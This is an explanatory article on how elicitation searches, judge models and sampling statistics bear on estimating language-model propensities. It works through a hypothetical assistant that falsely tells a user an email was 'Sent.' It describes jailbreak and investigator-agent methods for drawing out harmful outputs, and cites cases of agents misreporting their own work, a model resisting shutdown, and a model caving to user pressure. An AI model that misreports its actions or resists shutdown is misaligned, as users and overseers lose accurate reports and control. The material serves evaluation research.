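# What successful behavior elicitation shows about a language model's propensities

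## What an elicited behavior is and what a propensity is

Behavior elicitation is a way of testing language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A tester picks a behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or claiming to have done work that the model never did, and searches for inputs that make the model behave that way. Companies train their models to avoid most of the behaviors testers look for, so a few hundred ordinary conversations may well contain none of them.

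A successful search produces a transcript of an input and the output that followed. People tend to read such transcripts as evidence of a model's propensity, roughly its tendency to behave that way when nobody is trying to elicit the behavior. Inferring that tendency from a transcript takes some simple probability and a decision about what "propensity" means, since researchers use the word in at least three senses.

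### The parts of a search

In an elicitation, an *investigator* proposes prompts for a *target model*, the model under study, and a *judge* decides whether an output shows the behavior. The investigator may be a person, a program that mutates text, or a second language model. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule such as a text match, or a language model with written instructions.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used models in all three roles. The main target was Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They gave it ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained a second copy of Llama to guess the prompt from the response. Then they trained that copy further to favor prompts that made the desired response more probable. In some experiments the desired response was an exact string, while in others a judge model,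 which they call a verifier, checked the response against a rubric, such as whether it supports the false belief that deoxygenated blood makes veins look blue.

This is a search for the prompt that makes the target most likely to give the desired output. The training sometimes settled on prompts that began "repeat after me" and continued with the desired text. When a model obeys such a prompt, its output shows only that it follows instructions. Li and colleagues added a penalty for strategies found in earlier rounds, which gave them more varied prompts.

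They report a success rate of about 85% for hallucinations, which is the share of false beliefs on their test list for which the best of 25 prompts drew out a supporting response. The target model always output its most likely next word. Somebody who asks an ordinary question about veins might get the false answer far less often.

### A running example: the unsent email

A hypothetical company has a chat assistant that can draft emails but has no tool for sending them. A tester wants to know whether the assistant ever tells users that it has sent one. She has an investigator model write 10,000 prompts asking the assistant to send an email, collects one answer to each, and has a judge model flag any answer that says an email was sent. The judge flags one answer. In the prompt for that answer, the user pastes a log in which an assistant confirms that two earlier emails were sent. The user also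 complains about being late for a train and demands a one-word confirmation of the third email, and the assistant answers "Sent."

This example assumes the judge is right about the answer, which someone would have to check in a real case. The behavior is plausible, since *Agents of Chaos* describes language-model agents that reported deleting confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible.

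The tester now has an existence proof, a verified case showing that the behavior can occur. Her manager asks how often customers will see it.

### Which prompt arrives, and which answer comes out

A model's behavior in a conversation depends on chance in two ways. Users send different prompts, and the model draws its answer to any given prompt at random from many possible answers, so the same prompt can produce "I can't send emails" now and "Sent." a minute later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat these as two separate axes of safety evaluation and object that existing evaluations mostly explore the prompts and sample only one or a few answers to each. The 10,000-prompt search is an evaluation of this kind.

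To keep the two apart, let $x$ stand for a prompt, meaning everything the model receives: the operator's instructions, earlier turns, pasted documents. Let $B(o)=1$ if output $o$ shows the behavior. The *per-prompt rate* is

$$p(x) = \Pr[B(o)=1], \quad \text{with } o \text{ a fresh sample from the model's answers to } x.$$

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model's answer to a prompt $x$ shows a given behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query-risk. If $p(x)=0.02$, about two in a hundred fresh answers to that prompt will show the behavior. The probability depends on the prompt, the model and the sampler settings.

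The *usage distribution* $D$ gives each prompt's share of the traffic in a stated setting. The setting matters because the same model receives different prompts and instructions in a travel company's help desk than in a companionship app. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's models through the developer interface. They cautioned that many of their findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can add its own instructions and safety filters.

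Averaging the per-prompt rate over the usage distribution gives the *usage rate*:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[p(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x).$$

Suppose 2% of conversations with the assistant include a request to send an email, and the per-prompt rate averages 1 in 10,000 on those and is zero on all others. Then $r = 0.02 \times 0.0001$, or two in a million. At a million conversations a day, about two users a day would read a false confirmation. The manager was asking about $r$, but the tester has only one sampled response to one prompt.

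### Possible, likely on this prompt, frequent in use

Someone with the "Sent." transcript could claim that the behavior is possible ($p(x^*)>0$, where $x^*$ is the found prompt), likely on this prompt ($p(x^*)$ is large), or frequent in use ($r$ is large). The transcript establishes only that the behavior is possible. Even evidence that it is likely on this prompt would not show that it is frequent in use.

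A behavior that can be elicited may still be unlikely, because a search over many prompts gives a rare output many chances to appear. If each of the 10,000 prompts had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behavior, the search would still produce one hit on average, and running the successful prompt again would almost always give an honest answer. Angell and colleagues found that such low rates are common. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests with no trick wording. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. A tester who took only one answer per request would usually have missed these harmful answers.

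A behavior can also be likely on the found prompt but rare in deployment. The found prompt alone shows only that $r \ge D(x^*)\,p(x^*)$, and for a long, odd prompt $D(x^*)$ is close to zero, since probably no customer will ever type it. Customers might type something similar, but similar prompts can have very different rates. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request and compared the estimated rates. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was about 1 in 8 million for a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 28% for the worst paraphrase, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances. They concluded that the estimate for a single prompt is a poor proxy for behavior in deployment.

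A behavior can also be almost certain to turn up somewhere in use without being likely on any prompt at all. Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one case among $n$ prompts, with one answer to each, as

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr),$$

and this climbs toward 1 with enough prompts even when every $p(x_i)$ is tiny. The usage rate stays tiny all the same, because an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it.

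The table describes three invented versions of the email assistant. In the rows for the odd trigger and the copied pattern, only one of the investigator's 10,000 prompts happens to be of the relevant kind.

| Version of the assistant | Per-prompt rate | Chance that the search gives exactly one hit | Usage rate | False confirmations per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd trigger | 0.9 when a pasted log, a late train and a demand for one word coincide (1 in 10 million conversations), 0 elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.00000009 | 0.09 |
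| Faint habit | 0.0001 on every request to send an email (2% of conversations), 0 elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.000002 | 2 |
| Copied pattern | 0.5 whenever the conversation already contains a confirmation (1% of conversations), 0 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.005 | 5,000 |

The search result is unsurprising under all three. It is about two and a half times as likely under the odd trigger as under the faint habit, while the usage rates in the table span a factor of more than 50,000. The fraction 1 in 10,000 describes the investigator's prompts, so it would be a mistake to report it as the usage rate. It overstates that rate for the odd trigger and the faint habit, as one might expect when the investigator is aiming at the behavior. For the copied pattern it is too low by a factor of fifty, because customers constantly do something that the investigator tried once.

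### Three senses of "propensity"

In the plainest sense, a propensity is how often a model shows a behavior on a stated set of inputs. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measured how often AI agents chose a useful shortcut that broke a policy, in realistic tasks with little nudging toward the violation, and found such choices rare overall. The usage rate, which is how often a behavior occurs in real traffic, is also a propensity in this sense.

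The frequency of a behavior means little unless we know the inputs on which it was measured. Bowman and colleagues had an auditing model hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models under study, and averaged a judge's scores for each model. They wrote that the absolute values are not meaningful because the scores depend heavily on a "fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts". They thought that clear differences between models on the same seeds did generally reflect differences in behavior.

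Other researchers use "propensity" for what a model would do if it had the means. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) defines it as "the likelihood of a model to pursue harmful actions if empowered", and contrasts this "would-do" with the "can-do" of capability tests. The benchmark gives an agent simulated tools for tasks such as cyberattacks, so that its own skill no longer limits it. A safe tool and a harmful tool can both finish the task, but the safe one returns an error whenever the agent calls it. The agent sees explicit warnings about the harmful tool and faces added pressure, such as a deadline.

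The measurement here is conditional, and it fits into the usage rate as one of two factors:

$$r = \Pr(\text{opportunity}) \times \Pr(\text{behavior} \mid \text{opportunity}),$$

provided the behavior cannot occur without the opportunity. For the faint habit in the table, the conditional rate is 1 in 10,000 and the usage rate is fifty times lower, because only 2% of users ask for an email to go out. The conditional number is the one to look at if the company plans a redesign that will make many more people ask. It carries over only if the test's opportunities resemble the ones that users create, and a scenario full of pressure and failing tools may not resemble them.

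The most ambitious sense treats a propensity as a hidden trait that predicts behavior on tasks nobody has tested yet. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, criticize the usual aggregate rates for changing with the mix of situations in a benchmark. They instead place each model at a point $\theta$ on a scale for each trait, and give each task an "ideal band" from $b_l$ to $b_u$ within which a model will tend to succeed:

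$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta-b_l)\bigr)\,\sigma\bigl(a(b_u-\theta)\bigr).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter $a$ sets how steep the edges are, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The middle option has the highest expected value (\$15, against \$10 and \$5), so a chooser who is too reckless or too timid will choose wrong.

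They tested the approach on four traits, among them risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since set out rubrics to extend the method beyond those four. So far, the method has improved predictions only modestly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would get a question right, first from ratings of the skills the question demands, then from those plus ratings of its propensity demands. When the classifiers predicted results on each of six existing benchmarks after training on the other five, the added ratings improved the AUROC (a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.019 on average, and helped for 10 of 12 models. When questions from the same benchmarks appeared in training, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from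 zero. The classifiers used ratings of the questions, not the estimated $\theta$, so the results support the idea of a stable trait only indirectly.

Elicited behavior is hard to interpret as evidence of a trait. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) give the example of a researcher who builds a scenario in which a model resists shutdown. The model may have a general propensity for self-preservation, or the scenario may have worked only because a carefully built input can make a language model do nearly anything, self-preserving or not. The same concern applied to their own work at the UK AI Security Institute, because the first versions of their tests typically produced no cases of the behavior they wanted to study, and they had to rework the tests until some appeared.

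To address this, they vary a dozen features of each scenario, such as whether the model faces replacement, in random combinations, and use a regression to estimate how much each feature shifts the rate. The email tester could try a small version of this. If the assistant stops saying "Sent." once she deletes the pasted log, it was probably continuing a pattern in the prompt. If, even without a log in the prompt, it also confirms hotel bookings it never made and files it never saved, a broader trait of overclaiming becomes a much better explanation.

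### Capability

A capability is something a model can do, and a single success is strong evidence of one. If a model solves a hard chemistry problem on one prompt out of 10,000, and luck or a leaked answer does not explain it, the model can solve the problem, and someone who wants the solution will look for that prompt. Searching for the best prompt is therefore a suitable way to measure a capability. It does not estimate the usage rate, which is an average over prompts that users send for their own reasons.

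More capability also generally means more success, whereas either too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure, which is why the formula of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues includes a band. Regulators also use this distinction. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice: Key Takeaways*, the code's appendix on risk lists both capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and propensities, such as lawlessness or discriminatory bias, as sources of systemic risk.

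In practice, capability and propensity are easy to confuse. A model that never gives working instructions for a nerve agent may be unwilling, or it may be bad at chemistry, and its rate of giving them is zero either way. Capability isn't in question with the email assistant, since any chat model can write the word "Sent." But if the assistant has a real email tool, the confusion returns. When the tool fails silently and the assistant reports success, it may have missed the failure, or it may have a habit of telling hurried users what they want to hear, and these problems need different fixes.

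## Checking that an elicited behavior is real and repeatable

So far the tester has trusted the judge model that flagged "Sent." Before she reports a finding, she should read the transcript, test the judge, check that the prompt didn't dictate the answer, and sample more answers to the same prompt. The quicker checks come first because reading one transcript takes minutes, and sampling 200 more answers is pointless if the judge misread the first one.

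### Reading the transcript

Li and colleagues show two hallucinations that their investigator elicited from Llama. The first prompt is an ordinary question about what cues matadors use to provoke a bull. Llama answers that the movement and color of the cape trigger the animal's instinct to charge, which is close to a false belief on the test list, that red angers bulls. The second prompt is a first-person passage by someone a vampire has just bitten. Llama replies that the transformation is beginning and that an enzyme in the vampire's saliva is altering the person's DNA. This matches the listed belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, but most readers would say that Llama was continuing a horror story.

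Checking an elicited behavior requires reading the request as well as the answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). They found that some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Answering these questions would not violate a provider's policy under any reasonable reading, yet each answer counts as a safety failure.

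The tester should also define the behavior in writing before she reads more responses. For example, the definition "The assistant asserts that it sent an email" includes "Sent." and excludes "Your email is ready to send," but she will still have to decide whether it includes "It's on its way."

### Testing the judge

A judge can miss real cases and it can flag innocent ones. For a rare behavior the innocent ones matter far more. Let $\pi$ be the true share of outputs that show the behavior, $s$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of innocent outputs it flags). Then

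$$\Pr(\text{flag}) = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \Pr(\text{real}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.01% of outputs, and the judge catches every real case but has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Among a million outputs, it flags the 100 real cases and about 5,000 others, so about 98% of the flags are false alarms. Reporting the share of flagged outputs as the rate of the behavior would give 0.51%, about fifty times too high.

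A false-positive rate of 0.5% is realistic for a good judge. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compared two strong judge models with human raters and found 3 false positives in 200 for one and 1 in 200 for the other. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about tools that predict violent re-arrest, calculates how much more likely a flag must be on a real case than on any other for half the flags to be right. If 1% of cases are real, it must be at least 99 times as likely. By the same arithmetic, if 0.01% are real, it must be at least 9,999 times as likely.

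The tester's judge flagged one of 10,000 answers. If its false-positive rate were 0.5%, it would have flagged about fifty, so the rate on these answers must be much lower. But a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to produce one flag even if no answer showed the behavior. The tester can settle whether a single flag is correct by reading the answer, but she would need another method for thousands of flags.

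A researcher can check an automated judge by reading a random sample of the outputs it flagged and a smaller sample of those it didn't, ideally without knowing which is which. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), the annotator saw the conversation and the rubric but not the judge's verdict or the target model's name. The annotator read only ten transcripts per judge, which is enough to catch a badly miscalibrated judge but not to bound its error rate, as the paper cautions. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the reviewer could see the automatic labels and confirmed all of a transcript's labels in one step for 67 of the 90 transcripts, which makes agreement more likely.

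Raw agreement can also overstate how well a detector matches human labels. For one detector in that study, 75 of the 81 human labels were negative, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with the humans 93% of the time. The real detector's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.29.

In the example with a million outputs, a second judge with the same false-positive rate and independent errors would let through only 25 of the 5,000 false alarms, so 100 of the remaining 125 flags would be real. If it instead repeated a fifth of the first judge's mistakes, 1,000 false alarms would remain and only 9% of the flags would be real. Language models may well share mistakes because they often learn from similar text. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three judge models score every conversation and reports Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect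 agreement, 0 is chance) between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the behavior. Alpha measures agreement between the judges, who can agree on a wrong answer.

**A measured error rate.** If the tester knows $s$ and $f$ from a set of human-labelled outputs, she can solve the first formula for the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\Pr(\text{flag}) - f}{s - f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses it and includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates in its final interval. The estimator works well for common behaviors but is fragile for rare ones, because the judge's false-positive rate $f$ has to be known more precisely than the rate of the behavior itself. If the judge flags 0.51% of outputs and catches every real case, the formula gives 0.01% when $f$ is 0.5%, 0.11% when $f$ is 0.4%, and a negative number when $f$ is 0.6%.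 Finding one error in 200 labelled outputs is not enough to tell which of these values of $f$ is right, since that result is compatible with any $f$ from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

The formula also fails when a judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that no correction can then recover the true rate without independent human labels.

If the tester rewrites the judge's instructions until they score well on her labelled outputs, she should measure the judge's error rates on different outputs, since, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, choosing and scoring on the same data inflates the score. She should also measure the error rates separately for each target model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each misbehave 50% of the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured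 rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

### Ruling out a dictated answer

A judge can correctly identify an output as the target behavior even when the output shows very little about the model's propensities. Li and colleagues got Llama to produce 98.8% of a list of 574 harmful sentences word for word, but some of the successful prompts told it to respond to everything with the target sentence. To elicit a persona who cannot part with possessions, the investigator asked Llama to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone with that problem.

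Checking an elicited behavior includes asking whether a well-behaved assistant would have given the same output to the same prompt. For the rewriting request, it would have. The answer is less clear for some conversations in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which an investigator plays the user. In one, Llama correctly gives the time complexity of binary search, the investigator replies "You are wrong! Acknowledge your mistake!", and Llama says it made a mistake. The prompt demanded that admission, but a good assistant would have stood by its answer, so this is a real failure. However, the rate of this failure under such pressure is little evidence of how Llama responds when users politely ask whether its answer is right.

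In another conversation from the same study, the user doesn't dictate the model's response. They mention a shellfish allergy and later ask for popular seafood dishes that are easy to make, and Qwen3-8B starts its list with garlic butter shrimp.

The tester can also send the prompt to other models. If models with no record of the behavior give the same output, the prompt is probably the cause. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues more generally that a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. In the email case, the user demanded a one-word confirmation, which pushes toward "Sent." but does not require it, since "No" is also one word. Asking for "one word, sent or unsent" would show whether the false answer persists.

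### Selection bias in found prompts

Suppose an investigator writes 10,000 prompts, each with a 0.1% chance of eliciting the behavior, and samples one answer to each. About ten prompts will succeed, and each of these will have an observed success rate of 100%. But if the investigator sampled 200 new answers to each of the ten, only about two of the 2,000 answers would show the behavior, because the ten prompts succeeded by luck and are no better than the other 9,990.

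In practice the rates differ between prompts. A prompt gets onto the list of successes with probability $p(x)$, so the list favors prompts with high rates, and the average true rate of the prompts on it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p(x)]},$$

where the averages run over all the prompts the investigator wrote. If every prompt has a rate of 0.1%, this is 0.1%. Now suppose ten of the 10,000 prompts have a rate of 50% and the rest have 0.05%. The search again gives about ten successes, but this time about five come from the strong prompts and five are flukes, and the average rate on the list is 25%. The first round of results looks the same in both cases. Only resampling separates them.

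Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects any procedure that picks the best-looking candidate from a noisy comparison. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies it in systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the best. In its model, the winner's expected true lead over the average candidate is its measured lead multiplied by the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If all the prompts have the same true rate, that share is zero, and so is the winner's expected true lead.

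Investigators can avoid overestimating a prompt's success rate by using the first result only to choose the prompt, then estimating the rate from new samples. Using the same data to find an effect and to measure its size is circular analysis, and Järviniemi and colleagues list explicit measures against it among the contributions of their propensity study. Sampling each prompt several times does not remove the problem. A prompt that succeeded in 5 of 25 tries will probably succeed less often on new samples if it was the best of thousands.

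Fresh samples should come from new conversations with the same sampler settings that customers get. Some studies make the target always output its most likely next word, so every repetition returns the same answer and 200 repetitions provide no more information than one. The tester should also fix the number of samples in advance, because stopping when the result looks right brings the bias back. If the behavior occurs at a rate of 0.1%, 200 samples will contain no instance of it 82% of the time, so measuring rates that small requires methods other than plain resampling.

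### Success within *k* tries

Many papers report how often an attack succeeds at least once in $k$ tries. For one prompt with rate $p$ and $k$ independent answers, that probability is $1-(1-p)^k$. It grows quickly with $k$:

| Per-prompt rate | 1 try | 25 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 22% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 93% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

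Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published claim that the jailbreak Generation Exploitation, with an 89% success rate, beats the jailbreak GCG, with 31%. The evaluation of Generation Exploitation counted a request as a success if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while GCG got a single answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature (a setting that makes sampling more random) and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88% on that model, with a different judge.

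Inverting the formula recovers a rate from a success-within-$k$ figure for a single prompt, but not from an average over many prompts. If every prompt has a rate of 1%, then 22% of them succeed within 25 tries. If one prompt in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, the average rate is still 1%, but only 1% succeed within 25 tries. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at most sampler settings, while success within 49 tries rose with temperature because more prompts moved from a rate of practically zero to a small one.

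### What the investigator-agent studies measured

In the success rates of Li and colleagues, the 25 tries are 25 different prompts. For the jailbreaking experiments, their investigator first learned to guess prompts from 110,163 pairs of prompts and responses taken from real conversations. The penalty for strategies found in earlier rounds is the second term of this reward:

$$\log \Pr\nolimits_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) - \lambda \log \Pr\nolimits_{\text{earlier}}(x\mid y),$$

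where $y$ is the desired response, $x$ the prompt, $\lambda$ a weight, and the second probability is that of earlier investigators writing $x$. When the goal was a rubric rather than an exact string, one model first wrote a response that satisfied the rubric, and another then looked for a prompt that would draw out that response. Searching for the prompt directly worked much worse.

On a test list of 3,600 hallucinations, the fully trained investigator had a success rate of 85%. An investigator that had only learned to guess prompts from responses reached 81.7%, so most of the success did not depend on the later training. For "aberrant behaviors", which are personality problems taken from a psychiatric manual, the rates were 80.7% with the full training and 75.5% without it. On 50 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, the success rate was 100%, though Li and colleagues say the grader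 produces some false positives.

These figures measure how well the search covers a list of targets. If every prompt had the same chance of working on every false belief, a chance of about 7% per prompt would be enough to reach 85% within 25 prompts. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds should then have raised the figure above 99%, but Li and colleagues report 93%. Some beliefs must be much harder to elicit than others, or the prompts for a given belief must resemble one another. Neither figure measures how often a prompt would work if the target model's answers were sampled at random, or how often users would write a similar prompt.

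Huang and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of all generated conversations that succeed. Their investigator is a small model trained by reinforcement learning. During training, it writes one or two user turns and earns a reward when the target's reply shows the behavior. Across five target models, they report average success rates of 45% for making the target give up a correct answer, 19% for making it violate a preference the user had stated earlier, and 77% for making it produce harmful strings.

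This is closer to a rate, but it is measured over prompts from an investigator that has learned what works. Against Llama-3.1 8B, every single-turn challenge to a correct answer had the form "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The investigator also trained on the same 73 questions that Huang and colleagues used to score it. The headline averages contain a little selection bias too, because they match the results only if one takes the better of the one-turn and two-turn versions for each target model. On the first task, averaging either version alone gives 42% or 39%. These details matter little for a study that compares search methods, but they matter to someone who wants to read 45% as a propensity.

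Search doesn't always succeed more often than a fixed test. On stated preferences, the handwritten conversations from an existing benchmark succeeded 35% to 40% of the time against three of the five models, while the two-turn investigator succeeded 20% to 25% of the time. There were only 20 handwritten conversations.

Huang and colleagues checked their judges by hand. They also scored the results with a different model from the one that gave the rewards in training, so that the investigator could not score well by exploiting flaws it had learned in the reward model. On 345 jailbreaking outputs, 90% of the judge's flags were correct, and it caught 96% of the real cases. The share of correct flags would be much lower where successes are rare. If we assume for illustration that half of those outputs were real cases, the false-positive rate would be about 11%, and in traffic with a true rate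 of 0.01%, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

### Resampling the unsent email

The tester sends the found prompt in 200 new conversations, with the settings customers get, and reads all the answers herself. In 12 of them the assistant claims to have sent the email. She estimates the rate for this prompt at 12/200, or 6%.

For the uncertainty she can use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its lower end is the rate $p_L$ at which 12 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate $p_U$ at which 12 or fewer would:

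$$\sum_{i=12}^{200}\binom{200}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{200-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{12}\binom{200}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{200-i}=0.025.$$

Solving these gives a 95% interval from 3.1% to 10.2%.

She leaves the original "Sent." out of the count. Including it would barely change the estimate here (13/201 is 6.5%), but if all 200 new answers had been honest, including it would have raised the estimated rate from 0% to 0.5%.

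The result fits none of the three invented assistants in the earlier table. On this prompt, the assistant with the odd trigger would have given about 180 false confirmations, the one with the copied pattern about 100, and the one with the faint habit almost certainly none. The behavior is real and repeatable, but much less reliable than the first transcript suggested. A prompt that draws a false confirmation 6% of the time draws an honest answer the other 94%, so the 9,999 prompts that the judge did not flag may include others like it.

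## Measuring how often one prompt produces the behavior

Counting worked well for the tester's prompt, which produced the behavior 6% of the time, but lower rates take many more samples to measure. At a large company, even a habit as rare as the faint one, which appears 1 time in 10,000, misleads customers every day.

### The cost of counting

If she collects $k$ answers to one prompt and $h$ of them show the behavior, her estimate is $h/k$. The typical error of that estimate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

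$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p(x)}{k\,p(x)}}.$$

When a prompt rarely produces the behavior, the typical relative error in the estimated rate is about one over the square root of the expected number of hits (answers that show the behavior). The total number of answers hardly matters except through its effect on the number of hits. With ten expected hits, the typical error is about a third of the rate. If a researcher finds ten hits in 10,000 answers, her estimate is 0.1%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.048% to 0.18%. To expect ten hits, she needs 1,000 answers if the rate is 1%, but 100,000 if it is 0.01%.

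A run with no dishonest answers also puts an upper limit on the rate. A prompt that produces them at rate $p$ gives $k$ honest answers in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/k$. So, at 95% confidence, 200 honest answers rule out rates above about 1.5%, and 10,000 rule out rates above about 0.03%.

Angell and colleagues counted harmful answers directly so that they could compare the results with those of a method that takes less compute. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of requests that a safe model should refuse. They sent each request 10,000 times to each of five open models, for a total of more than 15 million answers. They sampled at temperature 1.0, where the model draws each word with exactly the probability it assigns to that word. A judge model scored every answer in steps from 0 to 1, and they classed scores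 of 0.75 or more as harmful. One answer that scored 0.75 warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then listed the steps "for educational purposes".

| Target model | Requests whose most likely answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
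| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column reports success within 10,000 tries, but a comparison between models can reverse as the number of tries changes. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each model gave only a few answers per request, but to more requests when each gave 1,000.

Which model is safer depends on how people use it. Suppose that for 10% of harmful requests, one model gives a harmful answer half the time, and that it always refuses the rest. Another model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time to every harmful request. After 10,000 answers to each request, the first model has given at least one harmful answer to 10% of the requests, and the second has done so for nearly all of them. But people who ask once get a harmful answer 5% of the time from the first model and 0.1% of the time from the second. The column in the table is the better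 guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps retrying, and the average rate is the better guide to ordinary use.

The last column is also sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 refusals, those mistakes alone would put 63% of requests in that column. It must have been more accurate than that on Olmo-3-7B, where only 17.9% of requests drew any flag. If its errors fall evenly across requests, that figure implies an error rate of at most about 1 in 50,000. Its error rate could be higher on another model's refusals, though, so some of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B may be false alarms.

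### Sampling from a less careful model

The method that takes less compute is to collect answers from a different model that often produces the behavior, then correct for the difference between the two models. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and they call the second model the proposal distribution, or proposal.

The correction is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give. It writes in tokens, each roughly a word, and gives each token a probability based on the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can also calculate the probability that it would give an answer written by another model.

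Let $T(o\mid x)$ be the probability that the target model gives answer $o$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(o\mid x)$ the probability that the proposal does. The per-prompt rate is the total probability of all the answers that show the behavior:

$$p(x)=\sum_o T(o\mid x)\,B(o)=\sum_o Q(o\mid x)\,\frac{T(o\mid x)}{Q(o\mid x)}\,B(o)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim Q}\bigl[w(o)\,B(o)\bigr], \quad w(o)=\frac{T(o\mid x)}{Q(o\mid x)}.$$

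The second step multiplies and divides by the same number. The result is an average over the proposal's answers, so one can draw $k$ answers from the proposal and compute

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(o_i)\,B(o_i).$$

A misbehaving answer that is 5,000 times as probable under the proposal as under the target counts as 1/5,000 of a hit. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every misbehaving answer that the target can.

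Suppose the tester wants to know how often the assistant falsely claims to have sent the email when asked, "Email Dana that the meeting moved to 3 pm." Suppose also that the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Her proposal is the same assistant with an added instruction to confirm every request as done, which makes it claim to have sent the email half the time. To keep the example small, the table allows only two wordings of the false claim.

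| Answer | Probability from the assistant | Probability with the added instruction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sent." | 0.00006 | 0.3 | 0.0002 |
| "I've emailed Dana." | 0.00004 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| All honest answers together | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 |

Among 500 answers from the proposal, about 250 are false confirmations. Their weights add up to 250 × 0.0002 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives a rate of 0.0001. The honest answers add nothing because $B$ is zero for them. If she had sampled 500 answers from the assistant, she would have had a 95% chance of seeing no false confirmations.

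Because the two false claims have equal weights, the method is extremely efficient here. The typical error after 500 answers is about 4.5%, and she would need about five million answers to match that by counting. The ideal proposal would give only misbehaving answers, in the same proportions as the target gives them:

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(o\mid x)=\frac{T(o\mid x)\,B(o)}{p(x)}.$$

Every answer would then have a weight of exactly $p(x)$, so a single answer would be enough to determine the rate. In practice nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so researchers approximate it.

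### Building a proposal from the target model

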